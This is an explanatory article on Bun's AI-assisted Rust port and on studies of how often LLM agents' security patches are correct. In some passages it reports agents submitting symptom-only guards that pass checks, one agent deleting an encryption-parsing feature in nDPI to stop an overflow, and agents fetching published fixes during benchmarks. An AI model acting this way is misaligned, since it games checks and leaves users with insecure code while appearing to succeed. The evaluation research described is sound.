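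The audit counted an unsafe block as removable only if safe code could not cause undefined behaviour in a release build after the change. Adding a debug assertion or hiding the block in a wrapper therefore doesn't count. For the four largest patterns, two classifiers judged each site, and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements. The figures for the other 11 patterns are estimates, so the 9,300 figure is approximate.

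The two largest patterns were objects that refer to themselves through raw pointers, and casts that turn a shared reference into a mutable one, which bypass the rule that the borrow checker enforces. The agents may still have followed the porting guide's rule on raw pointers, because a faithful translation carries over the pointers already in the Zig code. But the port passed the borrow checker partly because thousands of unsafe blocks exempted the hardest code from its checks. The 16,000 repaired errors are therefore weaker evidence of skill with ownership than they seem.

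The audit recommends eight steps. The first is to repair functions that are labelled safe but aren't, such as `PathString::init`. This doesn't reduce the number of `unsafe` blocks, but it is the right step to put first because many of those blocks are probably harmless.

In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most of the blocks (78%) were a single line, typically a pointer from C++ or a call into a C library. The share of unsafe lines, three to four percent, is about the same as in Android's Rust code. But Android's developers designed most of their interfaces for Rust, while Bun's came from Zig, which has no lifetimes, so Bun may not match Android's very low rate of vulnerabilities.

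### What the port improved

Sumner reports that the Rust version fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release, from crashes to wrongly coloured help text. The best-documented improvement concerns a leak in `Bun.build()`, which bundles a project's files. Sumner bundled the same 60-module project repeatedly in one process:

| Builds | Memory, Zig version | Memory, Rust version |
|---|---|---|
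| 500 | 1,914 MB | 526 MB |
| 1,000 | 3,506 MB | 586 MB |
| 2,000 | 6,745 MB | 609 MB |

The Zig version leaked about 3 MB with every build, so a development server that bundles on each request would eventually run out of memory. The team had tried to fix this in Zig but never merged the change, because without automatic clean-up it was hard to be confident that the code freed everything exactly once. The team also extended its leak detector to cover all native memory and fixed every leak it found.

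Prisma, an outside company, confirmed some of the gains. *We put Bun's Rust rewrite in production on Prisma Compute* describes a pool of database connections that stopped working after Prisma paused and resumed a machine. The pool still counted its dead connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Sumner quotes Prisma's Alexey Orlenko as saying that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly. But miscounting connections isn't a memory error, and the borrow checker would not have caught it, so this improvement probably came from other work on the new version.

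Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code. The port was therefore running on a very large number of machines two months before its first stable release, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

### The dispute

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch faults in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it missed so many in the Zig code. He blames Bun's bugs on haste and too little engineering effort, and cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as proof that careful engineering can prevent such bugs.

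The tests could be useful for the port without finding every old bug, because they were there to check that the new program does what the old one did, and they covered a great deal of behaviour. But Kelley is right about the behaviour they did not cover, and the 19 regressions are examples. "Unreviewed" is an overstatement, since two agents reviewed every change and Sumner read many of the files side by side. However, no person read all of the code, and the agents that reviewed it used the same model that wrote it.

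Kelley also disputes some of the claimed benefits. Sumner credits a speed-up of 2% to 5% to optimisation across languages, which Kelley says Zig had long supported. Kelley says the work that shrank Bun's program file had nothing to do with Rust. This is partly true, as Sumner attributes later reductions to linker settings and unused data. But Sumner attributes a first reduction of 4 to 7 MB to the rewrite, mainly because the Zig code had overused a feature that generates code at compile time.

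The two accounts conflict on whether Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version. Sumner says the team fuzzed it around the clock, while Kelley says the whole team told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be true only if the fuzzing began after those conversations. Kelley isn't neutral either, because Bun had donated $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation and was one of the language's best-known users. But Kelley, who had not expected the technology to be good enough, concedes that the port succeeded.

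Tero Piirainen writes as a disappointed user in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Sumner had promised the stable release for 7 July and then postponed it repeatedly. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and in one month a bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790. Piirainen argues that so many unsafe blocks defeat the purpose of the rewrite. Sumner had planned from the start to remove the blocks after the port, so this criticism would be fair only of a finished program. Whether people can supervise so many commits is more worrying.

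Defenders of the port point to the result. The developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, is astonished that AI could write a million lines and refine them into reliable software, even with the old program to compare against. Orosz quotes another developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the port was an incredible deal at $165,000 and that the model works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Few projects have both a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite, which Orosz says a team would need to repeat this.

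### Bun in late 2026

The first stable Rust version, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) lists over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, along with new features such as browser automation and image processing. The release is a poor test of the translation itself because it combines the port with months of other changes.

The same difficulty affects reports of breakage. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese engineer's migration log from November, described four things that broke when two small tools moved to the new version. For example, reading from a paused stream now returned one chunk instead of everything in the buffer, so part of the data went missing. Such differences needn't be translation errors, since Bun's release notes list deliberate breaking changes.

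Version 1.4.3, presented on 10 October in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 166 issues and added a TypeScript type checker ported from an existing one in Go. Version 1.4.4 was out by the end of that month and was still the latest in mid-November. Bun appears not to have published a new count of unsafe blocks since July, when the number had fallen by only about 3% from the May audit and most of the conversion to safe Rust remained to be done.

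Some of Bun's remaining risk lies outside the translated code. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also includes several large C and C++ libraries. In October, *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a vulnerability in a widely used decompression library. Researchers had demonstrated an attack that ran their own code on one build of Node.js, Bun's main competitor. Bun also needed the fix, and *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) notes that version 1.4.4 contains an updated decoder.

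## Patching memory errors in C and C++

Most existing C and C++ code is unlikely to move to Rust soon, so developers have to patch its memory errors in place. The compiler can't confirm that a patch works, because the faulty program already compiles and usually still compiles after a wrong patch. Often the only evidence of a fault is one input that makes the program crash under a sanitizer.

### A size that wraps around

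The following invented program loads greyscale images with one byte per pixel. It calls `new_image`, then `set_row` for each row, then `invert` if the file specifies a negative.

```c
struct image { uint16_t width, height, size; uint8_t *pixels; };

int new_image(struct image *img, uint16_t width, uint16_t height) {
    img->width = width;
    img->height = height;
    img->size = width * height;        // wraps above 65,535
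    img->pixels = malloc(img->size);
    return img->pixels != NULL;
}

void set_row(struct image *img, uint16_t y, const uint8_t *row) {
    memcpy(img->pixels + (size_t)y * img->width, row, img->width);
}

void invert(struct image *img) {
    size_t n = (size_t)img->width * img->height;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        img->pixels[i] = 255 - img->pixels[i];
}
```

The field `size` has 16 bits, so it can't hold a number above 65,535. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels needs 90,000 bytes, but the stored value wraps around to 24,464, and the program allocates only that much. The first 81 rows fit and the next one overruns the buffer. AddressSanitizer stops the program there and prints the locations of the illegal write in `set_row` and the allocation in `new_image`, but its output doesn't show which function is wrong.

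### From the sanitizer report to a patch

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a pipeline called Kumushi, which puts most of its effort into finding the function at fault. It works as follows:

1. Kumushi receives the source code, the proof of concept and the sanitizer's report.
2. A fuzzer alters the proof of concept for 12 hours and keeps the variants that still crash. Kumushi replays them and records every function that runs.
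3. Static analysis adds functions that use the same variables as the crashing line, or that are close to the reported functions in the chain of calls.
4. Kumushi scores these suspects and keeps the top 20. It drops library functions such as `memcpy`, which are hardly ever at fault.
5. An agent receives the report and the source code of the 20 functions. It can read the rest of the project and edit it.
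6. Kumushi compiles the patched program with AddressSanitizer, replays the proof of concept and runs the project's test suite. If a check fails, the agent gets the output and tries again. The first patch that passes all three checks ends the run.

The score in step 4 combines different kinds of evidence. A function may appear among the active calls at the crash, among those recorded when the program allocated or freed the memory, or in the traces of the variants. Each kind of evidence has a weight *w*, which depends on the type of error. Some kinds overlap, such as the records of allocating and freeing the same block, so Kumushi groups them into a family *f*. It counts the strongest item in full, multiplies the others by a discount *α*, and caps the sum at *c*:

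*s_f* = min(*c*, *w*₁ + *α*(*w*₂ + *w*₃ + …))

It then combines the families as if they were independent:

*s* = 1 − Π(1 − *s_f*)

Wang and colleagues give the example of a use-after-free in which one function appears in the crash record (weight 0.85), the freeing record (0.90) and the allocation record (0.65). With *α* = 0.25, the two memory records add up to 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. The function's score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925, compared with 0.85 for a function that appears only in the crash record. The ranking therefore favours functions that appear in several independent kinds of evidence. In the picture program, the allocation record would help the agent notice `new_image`.

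The prompt instructs the agent to explore the code before editing and to fix the code where the bad value arises, adding a guard at the crash site only as a last resort. It also forbids enlarging a buffer merely to absorb an overrun, as opposed to computing its proper size.

### A guard at the crash site

An agent that looks only at the line that crashed might patch `set_row`:

```c
void set_row(struct image *img, uint16_t y, const uint8_t *row) {
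    size_t start = (size_t)y * img->width;
    if (start + img->width > img->size) return;   // new
    memcpy(img->pixels + start, row, img->width);
}
```

The patched program compiles, and it passes the test suite if the test pictures are small. It no longer crashes on the proof of concept if that is a 300-by-300 picture whose file doesn't specify a negative, because `set_row` skips the rows that don't fit. But if a file for a picture of that size does specify a negative, `invert` still processes all 90,000 pixels and writes 65,536 bytes past the end of the buffer. The program also silently drops the bottom 219 rows of the picture.

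The correct patch leaves `set_row` alone and changes the declaration and the computation of the size:

```c
struct image { uint16_t width, height; size_t size; uint8_t *pixels; };

img->size = (size_t)width * height;    // in new_image
```

Both functions now have the room they need. If the file format allowed at most 65,535 pixels, the right patch would instead make `new_image` reject larger pictures.

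*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby that compiles programs to bytecode and runs them on a virtual machine. The compiler used the wrong limit when deciding whether to pack a call's arguments into an array, so the virtual machine sometimes treated an ordinary value as a pointer to an array. An agent added a type check where the virtual machine crashed. This protected assignments to part of a string, but similar assignments to part of an array still read out of bounds. When the first argument was itself an array, the check passed and the program continued with the wrong arguments.

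### Why wrong patches pass

A correct patch compiles, stops the reported crash and leaves working features intact, so it almost always passes Kumushi's three checks. It can fail if, for example, a test expects the faulty behaviour or the proof of concept also triggers a second bug. In the terms used earlier for checkers of unfinished code, the checks are nearly complete but far from sound, because incorrect patches can pass them too.

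A wrong patch fails only if the proof of concept or the test suite reaches code that is still broken. The proof of concept is a single input. The test suite predates the discovery of the bug and evidently didn't expose it, so it may well not exercise the neighbouring code either.

The repair loop adds to the problem because it keeps searching until a patch passes the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a November audit of 33 studies, mostly on Java and Python, describes an experiment in which agents repaired real projects using model-generated tests. Among the first patches to pass those tests, 21.8% failed hidden tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with GPT-4o. After further refinement against the visible tests, the shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. The number of patches that passed both sets of tests also grew, but more slowly than the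 number that passed only the visible ones.

A guard can also reject valid input. In PHP, whose interpreter is written in C, the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the interpreter treated a list as text. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two patches for this bug. The developers' patch corrects the condition that distinguishes the argument types. A more defensive patch reports an error unless both arguments are text. It stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

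Rust's compiler checks every path, but essentially only for memory safety. Tests can check any property their authors thought to write down, but only on a few paths. A safe Rust version of the picture loader could compile with the same wrapped size, but `set_row` and `invert` could not write outside the buffer on any input, because they would panic first. No compiler would detect the missing rows in the guarded version, but a test with a large picture would. For a patch in C, tests also have to provide the evidence of memory safety.

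### Results on 178 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues ran Kumushi, Codex, PatchAgent and LoopRepair, all with GPT-5.2, on 178 known bugs from 30 open-source C and C++ projects. About two thirds of the bugs were out-of-bounds accesses. Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent, and PatchAgent relies on the model's own reading of the code. LoopRepair produced almost no patches, mainly because its analysis engine failed on nearly all the programs.

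The researchers fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours. Three graduate students with experience in vulnerability research then reviewed each patch that survived, without knowing which tool had written it. They decided by majority vote whether the patch repaired the cause or only the symptom.

| | Kumushi | Codex | PatchAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the three checks | 175 (98%) | 174 (98%) | 154 (87%) |
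| Also survived 12 hours of fuzzing | 152 (85%) | 153 (86%) | 128 (72%) |
| Also judged to repair the cause | 129 (72%) | 119 (67%) | not reviewed |
| Average model cost per bug | $4.02 | $0.86 | $0.16 |

Of the 175 Kumushi patches that passed the three checks, 46 (26%) failed at one of the two later stages. A few of these may have been correct, since the fuzzer can find a different bug and reviewers can be mistaken. Each pair of reviewers agreed on whether a patch fixed the cause or a symptom in 81% to 86% of cases.

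The difference between Kumushi's 129 root-cause repairs and Codex's 119 could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when reviewers compared the patches directly. On the 144 bugs for which both tools had a surviving patch, they preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the rest equal. Wang and colleagues attribute Kumushi's advantage to the ranking of suspect functions. But Kumushi's prompt also included a few paragraphs of instructions to prefer root-cause repairs, which Codex did not receive, and these may account for some of the gain. Kumushi also cost almost five times as much as Codex, not counting the fuzzing.

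A bug in the audio library libsndfile shows how an agent can find the cause and still patch the symptom. In one compressed format, each block of data starts with four bytes per audio channel, and the decoder then reads groups of four bytes per channel. With two channels, a 24-byte block consists of an 8-byte header and two groups of eight. A malformed file could declare 20 bytes, so the last group would be incomplete and the decoder would run past its buffer. Codex worked out that the rest of the block had to divide evenly into groups. It then read a lot of related code, dropped most of that requirement and guarded the individual writes in the decoding loop. Kumushi put the requirement in the function that first reads the file's header:

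```c
if (blockalign < 4 * channels ||
    (blockalign - 4 * channels) % (4 * channels) != 0)
    return SFE_WAV_BAD_BLOCKALIGN;
```

Codex did better on another mruby bug. The compiler replaced an instruction with a longer one after it had already set the target of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. The crash came much later, in the virtual machine. Kumushi's analysis couldn't connect the crash to the compiler error, and Kumushi added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to decode the bytecode, found that the jump was off by one byte, and added the missing condition in the compiler.

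All 178 bugs were public, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on some of the developers' fixes. Shen and colleagues measured this risk on another set of public C and C++ bugs, where on average 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the published ones. Its success rate on new bugs could therefore be lower.

### Patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is harder to check than an ordinary program. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix kernel bugs, reports that the kernel has no test suite that captures correct behaviour. A repair tool usually has one program that triggers the crash. Many of the rules a patch must follow, such as those on locking and memory ownership, are known to developers but not written down.

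A crash may also be an unreliable test of a patch, because some bugs don't cause one every time. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng et al., 2025) tested patches for 143 kernel memory errors and found that about a third of the bugs crashed the kernel only some of the time. Its system, RGym, therefore runs the triggering program in 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. If a bug had a 10% chance of showing up in any one machine, a useless patch would pass a test on one machine 90% of the time, but a test on 26 machines only about 6% of the time (0.9²⁶). An earlier system had reported a success rate of 5.4% using a single machine, but its rate in RGym's tests was 1.4%.

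RGym's own repair agent stopped 38% of the crashes with GPT-4o and up to three retries, and 43% with GPT-5 Thinking at the first attempt. Shehada and colleagues then inspected 31 of the GPT-4o patches that had stopped the crash:

- 10 were plausibly correct, because they did the same as the developers' fix.
- 7 changed the right functions but didn't properly address the cause.
- 14 were wrong. They stopped the crash and had little or nothing else in common with the developers' fix.

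These figures are out of date, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The sample was also small. With 14 wrong patches out of 31, the true share of wrong patches could be from about 30% to 60%. Comparing patches with the developers' fix may also count a valid but unusual repair as wrong.

Newer agents stop many more kernel crashes. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) collected 534 recent bugs and tested agents that stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt. A language model judged that only about 20% of the patches had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. A correct patch can differ from the developers' fix, so the share of correct patches is probably higher than 20%, but the experiment doesn't show how much higher.

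### What counts as correct

The choice of criterion can change a published success rate more than the choice of tool. In PatchDiff, for example, Wu and colleagues studied 877 patches that three repair systems had written for Python projects. All had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 68 failed when the researchers ran the developers' remaining tests. The researchers also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' version, and 260 patches behaved differently, including 45 of the 68 that had failed the developers' tests.

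A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, usually because a requirement was unclear. The table applies several definitions to the same patches. The two middle estimates assume that the 77 are typical of the 260.

| A patch counts as wrong if it | Wrong patches out of 877 |
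|---|---|
| Fails the benchmark's usual tests | 0 |
| Fails any of the developers' tests | 68 (8%) |
| Fails a developers' test, or a person would judge it wrong | about 129 (15%) |
| Fails a developers' test, or a person would judge it wrong or be unsure | about 270 (31%) |
| Fails a developers' test or differs from the developers' version | 283 (32%) |

Studies of C and C++ show larger gaps because many of them first judge a patch by a weaker criterion, whether it stops the crash. Le and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 25 bugs. Its patches stopped 23 of the crashes (92%), but only 9 patches (36%) passed the test that the developers had written for their own fix. When the researchers didn't tell the agent how to build and test each project, the number of crashes it stopped fell by five (20 percentage points), but the number of patches that passed the developers' test fell by only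 two.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of 213 tasks, but solved only 59.2% when a patch also had to stop related crashes and preserve normal behaviour. These tasks were harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause lies outside the functions active at the crash. Of the 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the further checks, 41 were incomplete guards near the crash. Other agents sometimes removed the affected feature. In the network library nDPI, one agent prevented an overflow by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

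Wu and colleagues decline to average such rates because the bugs, tools and definitions differ. Stricter checks appear to help. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in C and Java, manual review found that 20 of 53 Claude Code patches were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 16% and 21% for two of the more accurate competitors. The more accurate systems tended to test with several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) uses exploits to guide the repair itself.

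But a stricter check can also reject good patches. When researchers strengthened the tests of a 500-task benchmark, they had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the developers' solution. Human reviewers can also disagree. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a finding that 7% of human-written security patches fail to remove the vulnerability completely and another 5% introduce a new one.

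Better checks don't by themselves produce better patches. Opad, a tool that looks for crashes and memory errors in patched programs, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches in one test. When its developers built it into a repair system, the system correctly repaired just one more bug.

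## How often frontier models' security patches are right

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password reported a test of models' patches for flaws probably too recent for the models to have learned the fixes in training. About a quarter of the patches were right. The security company Trail of Bits replied in September that the test was misleading and that 86% of the patches it counted had blocked the exploit supplied with the bug.

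### The FLAWED study

The test is called FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious vulnerabilities that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. At least three of them aren't memory errors. One of the six is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a local user gain higher privileges. Another is a use-after-free in Chrome's file-access code on macOS. The other four let an attacker run code through the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java library Spring AI or Google's coding agent Gemini CLI.

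The developers' fix for each flaw had to change several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team also wanted flaws so serious that defenders might turn to a language model to fix them quickly.

The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches in three modes. In the first, the model had a single attempt. In the second, it could revise its patch after a validator had tested it. In the third, it explored the code freely. The nine prompts for each flaw varied in style, detail and accuracy, and some named the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix. Running every combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. The researchers discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the published fix.

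A patch counted as a full success if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models graded every patch, and the researchers averaged the two grades. Two of the table's figures (24.7% and 7.4%) come from 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*. The rest come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary that the company revised in October.

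| Share | Of which patches | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0% | All 6,080 | Full success |
| 20.1% | All 6,080 | Flaw closed, but the program's behaviour wrongly changed |
| 53.9% | All 6,080 | Flaw left open, a new one added, or both |
| 31% | Those whose prompts contained only correct information | Full success |
| 24.7% | Those whose prompts gave no advice on the fix | Full success |
| 15% | Those whose prompts were wrong about the cause or the fix | Full success |
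| 7.4% | Those whose prompts suggested a plausible but wrong fix | Full success |

Most of the 53.9% are incomplete repairs. According to 山下, 51.5% of all patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% introduced a new one, so about 2% did both. 山下 also describes runs in which the model's tools returned information that contradicted the prompt, but the model still followed the prompt.

Even some of the successful patches were fragile. The Spring AI flaw let user input reach an evaluator that could run arbitrary expressions. A robust fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. Both models often left the original evaluator in place and neutralised certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack but may not stop others. 1Password found this kind of weakness in more than a third of the patches that closed the flaw. If the weakness was equally common among the full successes,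 at most about 17% of all patches were both complete and robust.

### Trail of Bits' reply

Trail of Bits published *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* on 15 September. Wheeler summarises its objections to the benchmark in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding attempts that seemed to have used the published fix, but it said this figure is far too generous as a measure of repair.

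Trail of Bits isn't neutral, because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme for repairing open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of that programme's patches. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the company was the most recent former employer of all three of the paper's authors.

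A patch that blocks one exploit is plausible but not necessarily correct, so 86% of patches can be plausible while only 26% are correct. For example, if the exploit for Spring AI depends on a quotation mark, a patch that only neutralises quotation marks is plausible, but it is incorrect if another attack works without them.

The table compares this gap with those in two other experiments, another by Le and colleagues and the one by Shen and colleagues described above. The gap in the last row is only approximate because its two figures cover different sets of patches.

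| Bugs | Model | Stops the known exploit or crash | Meets a stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 in C, C++, Go and Rust | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% (developers' own test for the fix) |
| 213 in C and C++ | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% (related crashes and normal behaviour) |
| Six complex flaws (FLAWED) | ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% of 3,067 | 26.0% of 6,080 |

Showing a model the exploit can widen the gap between the share of its patches that block the exploit and the share that pass the developers' test. For each of 62 Go bugs, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the source code of a small program that triggers the bug. The share of patches that blocked this program rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, while the share that passed the developers' test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

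### How far to trust the 26%

Whether the misleading prompts explain the low average depends on which success rate one uses for the accurate ones. If it is the 31% that 1Password gives for prompts with only correct information, the misleading prompts account for little of the failure. But flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique by Davi Ottenheimer, quotes figures from the August paper of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 31% and the 65.0% presumably cover different groups of prompts. If the 65.0% is closer to what a well-informed developer would get, Trail of Bits' objection is strong.

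Wrong information also occurs in practice, however. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project received 45 vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. By early November he had assessed 34, and 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. A tool that patches whatever a report describes will often start from a mistake. The misleading prompts are therefore a fair test of an unsupervised pipeline, though they measure the models' abilities poorly.

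The grading is a more serious problem. Ottenheimer points out that the automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, and that the paper itself documents two large errors:

- **Copy Fail:** The graders treated the kernel developers' fix as the right answer. That fix contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which the developers corrected in the next commit. The models' patches reproduced the error 248 times, and the graders noticed it 24 times.
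- **Chrome:** About 40% of the patches that had the right overall design didn't remove the use-after-free. They moved it into a function that runs later. The graders passed many of these as full successes.

Ottenheimer concludes that the 26% figure is false. But both errors make the models look better. If the graders had caught all 248 Copy Fail patches, the share of patches that added a vulnerability would have been about 8%, not 4.5%, and the share of full successes would have been the same or lower. Any grading errors that made the models look worse are unknown.

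The main limitation is the small number of flaws. A thousand patches for one vulnerability provide a lot of evidence about that vulnerability but very little about others, so for most purposes this is a sample of six, and 1Password reports that success rates varied considerably between them. Shen and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 56.8% of their tasks with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. This is more than twice FLAWED's average of 26%, even though their bugs were also harder than usual. The bugs, the prompts and the grading must account for the difference, so the 26% is not an estimate of how often a frontier model's patch is right in general.

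FLAWED also has no human baseline. Ottenheimer found two cases in the paper where the human developers' first fix could be checked, and both fixes were defective. One was the kernel fix, and the other was a fix in the web server freenginx that let a client crash the program. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that models' patches should be compared with human developers' patches rather than with perfect ones.

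1Password revised the paper on 26 October. The new title restricts the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the company accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. Hoodlet is not an author of the revision.

### Treating each patch as a new target

*P2Patch*, an October 2026 study, avoids the dispute over graders because it counts a patch as incomplete only when an exploit gets past it. The system has one agent that attacks and one that repairs, and it works as follows:

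1. The attacking agent receives a description of the flaw and writes an exploit. If none works on the original program, the run ends.
2. The repairing agent edits the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same weakness in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the repairing agent has to block both the new exploit and the first one. Then the attack starts again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
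5. At the end, P2Patch replays every exploit and checks that features which worked before still work. It rejects the patch if any exploit succeeds again.

Separate software decides whether each agent has succeeded. It runs each exploit and records it as working, blocked or inconclusive. The inconclusive category is needed because exploits also fail when the program no longer builds, so a patch that broke the build would otherwise appear to block every exploit.

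The researchers ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. The true share of incomplete patches is probably higher, since the search can miss exploits. The 41% figure is not far from FLAWED's 51.5%, and it comes from a much broader set of flaws and from exploits that ran. This is the best evidence that FLAWED's main finding is real, even if its percentages aren't reliable.

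A bug in plexus-utils, a Java library for building software, shows how a patch can be almost right. The library unpacks archives into a directory. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where `..` means the directory above, and the library would write it outside the intended place. In 2016 the developers added a check that in essence does this:

```java
if (!file.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
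    throw new IOException("outside the target directory");
```

If the archive belongs in `/tmp/x/target`, the name `../escape.txt` leads to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. That path doesn't begin with `/tmp/x/target`, so the library rejects the file. But `../target_EVIL/f` leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which does begin with those characters, although it is in a different directory. The check lets it through. The developers repaired this in 2025 by resolving both paths fully and comparing against the directory's name plus a separator:

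```java
if (!filePath.startsWith(dirPath + File.separator)
        && !filePath.equals(dirPath))
```

Human developers wrote the incomplete check, and it survived for nine years, although an attacker who reads it can see the gap quickly.

To measure the effect of the extra rounds, the researchers tested the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. Claude Code, working from the same descriptions in a single pass, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fixes block. P2Patch blocked 84.7%, leaving about 30% fewer unblocked. Of the attacks that still work after the official fix, Claude Code blocked 42.1% and P2Patch blocked 62.5%. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps in the official fixes, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix.

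These percentages are of attacks, not patches, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates in the other studies. About 15% of the attacks that the official fixes stop still got through. A patch that blocks more than the official fix may also reject valid input, and P2Patch can detect this only if its regression checks include such input.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Benchmarks can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the quality of the patches. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes examples that Le and colleagues collected from their own experiments with Claude Code. One agent searched the web and fetched the published fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's version history for an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line, as a sensible developer might. A third could read a configuration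 file that led it to the correct patch. In FLAWED, the 400 discarded attempts were about 6% of the total.

Other faults make the models look worse. If an agent writes its own test in the same file as the developers' test, the two can clash, and an automatic grader may count a correct patch as a failure. In one full run, such clashes occurred in about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues now restore the test files before grading. In their setup, Claude Code also tried to send every command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. It couldn't reach that model, so each command waited about two minutes, and large projects ran out of time.

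Pogorelec suggests that buyers of repair tools ask whether the agent could access the internet or the project's history, how the test counted timeouts, what build instructions the prompt included, and whether a patch had to do more than stop the crash to score.

### Newer models

Le and colleagues also compared three generations of Claude on their 112 bugs. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 77.7% to 90.2%, and the share that passed the developers' test rose from 43.8% to 60.7%. The second improvement, 17 percentage points, is larger than the first, although they call it marginal. Among patches that stopped the crash, the share that failed the developers' test fell from 44% to 33%, so newer models are getting better at real repairs as well as at suppressing symptoms.

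Results from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge support the same conclusion. The Claude Code patches mentioned earlier, written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly repaired 33 of the contest's 63 vulnerabilities (52%). Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best agents of early 2026 repaired about 45 of the same 63 (71%). The share of accepted patches that were correct rose from about 62% to 80%.

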